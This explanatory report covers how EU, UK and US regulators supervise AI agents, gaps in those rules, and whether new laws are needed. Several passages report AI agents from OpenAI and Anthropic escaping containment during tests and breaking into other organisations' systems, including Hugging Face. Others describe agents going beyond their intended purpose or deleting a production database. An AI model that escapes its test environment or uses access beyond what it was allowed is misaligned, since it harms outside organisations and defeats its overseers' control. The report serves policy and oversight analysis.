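| White House accord | Voluntary | None in law |

General-purpose models can do many different tasks, and most AI agents are built on them. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Commission's AI Office supervises the providers of these models. The office also supervises AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model, and those built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise other AI systems. If OpenAI sold an invoice agent built on its own model in the EU, the AI Office would supervise it, but a national authority would supervise a start-up selling a similar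 agent built on that model.

The RAISE Act covers developers of the most advanced models and requires them to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Its fines are small compared with the EU's. If a breach saved a developer $600,000, a fine of $1 million would deter the breach only if the chance of paying were above 60%.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. If the audits happen on a fixed schedule, they will work like the advance commitment described above. In California, the 2025 version of SB 813 would let the state approve private bodies to certify AI systems, and the 2025 version of AB 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors.

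A company that breaks its promise under the White House accord to work with an outside auditor or evaluator may be embarrassed, but no regulator can fine it for that alone. Bills pending in Congress on incident reporting and shutdown could create legal duties if they pass.

The proposed Digital Fairness Act targets agents that make purchases for consumers. According to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), a consumer would choose whether to confirm every contract, only some (such as those above a set price), or none. An agent would have to disclose any payment its provider received for proposing a contract and then get the consumer's confirmation, even if the consumer had chosen to confirm none. The rules would apply 12 months after the law entered into force. They would not cover the invoice agent, which acts for a business.

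### What regulators have done so far

#### The European Commission

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, less than a month after its powers began. According to Mondaq, one set asked about the safety, security, external testing and monitoring of models, and the other asked more than 30 companies about copyright and their training data. The AI Office can impose fines for incorrect or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate a model itself. The Act also lets the Commission order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the EU market.

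On 6 November, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their agents had escaped from tests and entered other organisations' systems. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, as saying both companies had reported incidents, as the law requires. But the Commission still didn't know how many incidents had occurred or which had taken place in Europe. It had learned of some from the press, and Virkkunen said companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

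A penalty for concealment gives a company a reason to report violations it knows about, but not to look for others. This is a serious weakness in any system based on self-reporting, and regular outside audits would give companies a reason to look.

By early December, the Commission had not fined either company. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who expected formal proceedings in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

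If proceedings begin, the companies may argue that the AI Act doesn't cover models they are still testing, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who accepts that the rules don't apply during testing but says they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The exemption doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", which may help the Commission. But that phrase normally refers to planned trials, and these companies had intended to keep their agents isolated, so a court may have to decide whether the exemption applies.

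#### UK regulators

*Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026) explains how existing law applies to personal AI agents. It is a joint statement, dated 30 October, by the four members of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum: the FCA, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, and Ofcom, which regulates communications. *Agentic AI Is Not Outside Existing Rules, Regulators Say* (Poultney, 2026) summarises the regulators' position that organisations that deploy autonomous agents remain responsible for how they use them and for complying with existing law.

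The FCA applies the same principle to financial firms. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that a firm and its senior managers remain responsible even if a third party supplies the AI system. Holding managers responsible can strengthen deterrence, because otherwise a manager might earn a bonus by cutting back on checks and leave before the company pays the fine.

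In October, the ICO confirmed that it had made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent testing and deployment of agents. It said autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance", but announced no penalty. Its formal investigation of the Grok AI system was still open at the end of October, according to Burges Salmon's *Ten AI Giants, One Regulator And A Lesson For Everyone Else* (2026).

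UK regulators have obtained some changes without imposing penalties. After the ICO scrutinised the largest developers, ten of them changed their data protection practices or promised to. When Meta launched its personal agent Muse in the UK in November, it amended its consumer terms after talks with the CMA and agreed to let the ICO monitor the product. The monitoring is voluntary, though Meta knows that the ICO could use its formal powers instead.

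The ICO plans to publish guidance on agents in spring 2027. Malcolm (2026) says in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* that the regulator will act against organisations that rush to market without considering privacy or giving users meaningful control.

#### US authorities

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, has opened an investigation into AI developers. Virkkunen said several US states were also investigating. An investigation can lead to a penalty, but it is not a finding that a company broke the law.

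### Where the rules leave gaps

#### Tools the agent chooses during a run

The AI Act does not define an agent. Nannini and colleagues consider this deliberate, because the Act regulates AI systems whatever their design. But the duties it imposes depend heavily on a system's intended purpose, and an agent that chooses its own tools can go beyond that purpose.

If the invoice agent could connect to any online service, it might find a credit-scoring tool and start using it to decide whether to pay a self-employed supplier early. Assessing a person's creditworthiness is a high-risk use, so the company could face duties it hadn't prepared for. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if its behaviour changes in ways nobody can trace. They advise providers to list all of an agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems,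 along with the people it affects.

Such a list is useful only if it stays complete. The company could keep it complete by blocking every unlisted tool and reviewing its own legal duties before adding one. That would make the agent less flexible, which matters little for an agent that pays invoices but more for a research assistant that has to find new sources.

#### Several firms in one chain

When a company builds an agent on another company's model, EU law regulates the model and the agent separately. The model's provider has one set of duties, and the agent's provider has another. If the agent is high-risk, its deployer has duties too. These firms may all meet their own duties and still leave a problem that none of them was responsible for preventing.

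Data protection law has a similar difficulty. It distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. SCL's *When AI Acts* points out that it is much harder to tell which firm has which role when different firms supply an agent's model, tools, data sources and coordinating software.

The DRCF, a group of UK regulators, has warned that opaque interactions and cascading errors in systems with several agents "may make it harder to establish responsibility", as quoted by the law firm Wiggin. Some respondents to the DRCF asked for traceable logs of agents' actions, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026).

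A simple solution is to hold one firm responsible for a violation and let it recover money from the other firms involved. The FCA's approach does this for regulated firms. A bank customer who loses money doesn't have to work out whether the bank's software supplier or the model's developer caused the fault. But a small deployer may be responsible for a model it cannot inspect, and its contract may prevent it from recovering much from the developer.

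#### Agents without an identifiable operator

A regulator cannot fine an AI agent, so it has to find the person or company responsible. That may be impossible if someone rents a server under a false name, pays with stolen money and installs a freely available model. Requiring operators to register won't stop people who are willing to lie.

The most useful enforcement targets may be the businesses an agent depends on. A hosting company can shut down the server, and a bank can refuse a payment. A developer can also cut off access to a model it runs itself, but not to a copy that someone has downloaded. These measures require less evidence than a fine because they are easier to reverse, but businesses that must act on suspicion alone will sometimes cut off legitimate users.

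The FCA has asked financial firms to work out how they will recognise an agent, confirm what consent it has and establish what it is allowed to do. It also asked them to consider whether to accept payments instructed by agents at all. If banks generally refused payments from unidentified agents, anonymous operators would find it harder to profit, though they could still cause other kinds of harm.

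#### Foreign developers

The AI Act applies to companies that sell models in the EU even if they have no office there, and it generally requires foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU. Collecting a fine may still be difficult if a company has no assets in the EU. The threat of losing access to the EU market is stronger, but only for companies that want to sell there.

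Some foreign developers respond to pressure. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, was one of the ten developers that changed, or promised to change, their data protection practices after the ICO scrutinized them. This doesn't show that DeepSeek would pay a large fine or obey an order to withdraw a model.

Enforcement can also turn into a diplomatic dispute. Bloomberg notes that EU proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could increase tensions with the US, where President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. A regulator can partly avoid this by acting against local deployers, who are easier to reach. But a deployer cannot fix a fault in a foreign company's model and may only be able to stop using the model.

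### Should governments pass new laws?

Existing law covers much of what agents do. A company that breaks data protection law through an agent has still broken it, and the FCA can act against a firm that offers regulated financial services without authorisation, whatever technology it uses. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA is not yet asking for new powers over AI. Its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told a parliamentary committee in October that the priority was to use existing powers fully. He accepted that the boundary of regulation may eventually have to move, because tools that give general information instead of individual recommendations currently fall outside it.

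Courts can also adapt older laws. In August 2026, according to William Fry, a US appeals court ruled in a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, whose Comet agent shops for users. The court lifted a temporary ban on the agent and held, on the evidence before it, that the user who directs the agent is the person accessing Amazon's systems under the main US law against computer hacking. This makes a person responsible for the agent's actions without a new statute, but it could be unfair to users if an agent did something they never asked for and could not prevent.

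New statutes also risk going out of date or covering the wrong products. Wiggin reports that businesses would prefer duties that depend on what a system does, how autonomous it is and how much harm it could cause, rather than rules that simply divide tools into agents and non-agents. A company would find it harder to evade such duties by changing how it describes its product.

Critics argue that waiting for courts leaves victims without clear rights. Compare the Cloud's *Autonomous AI agents are acting without legal accountability, ACM council warns* describes a brief from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computer scientists. The ACM found no case law that settles who is responsible when an agent causes harm, such as deleting a company's production database. The ACM's European policy committee says in *Influential Policy Group Proposes Fundamental Rethinking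 of AI Regulation in Europe* (2025) that existing EU rules are insufficient for agents, and calls for continuous oversight. An essay on AIhub argues that accountability has weakened as agents have spread, because the EU has delayed enforcement of parts of the AI Act and withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive.

Someone can be responsible even if no court has ruled, though the critics are right that uncertainty is harmful. For an identifiable deployer such as the invoice company, existing law is often a good starting point. The stronger argument for new law concerns evidence. Existing duties may require the company to take reasonable care but not to record each call-back, report a near miss or admit an auditor.

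Regulators can close part of this gap without a new statute. The FCA plans to apply its current incident-reporting rules to serious AI failures and near misses, according to Legal 500. But regulators in other fields may have no similar rule to extend. Only a legislature can guarantee that audits continue after several years without a breach. Legislators also have to decide how far the law covers models not yet on sale. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test, before any customer had agreed to use them.
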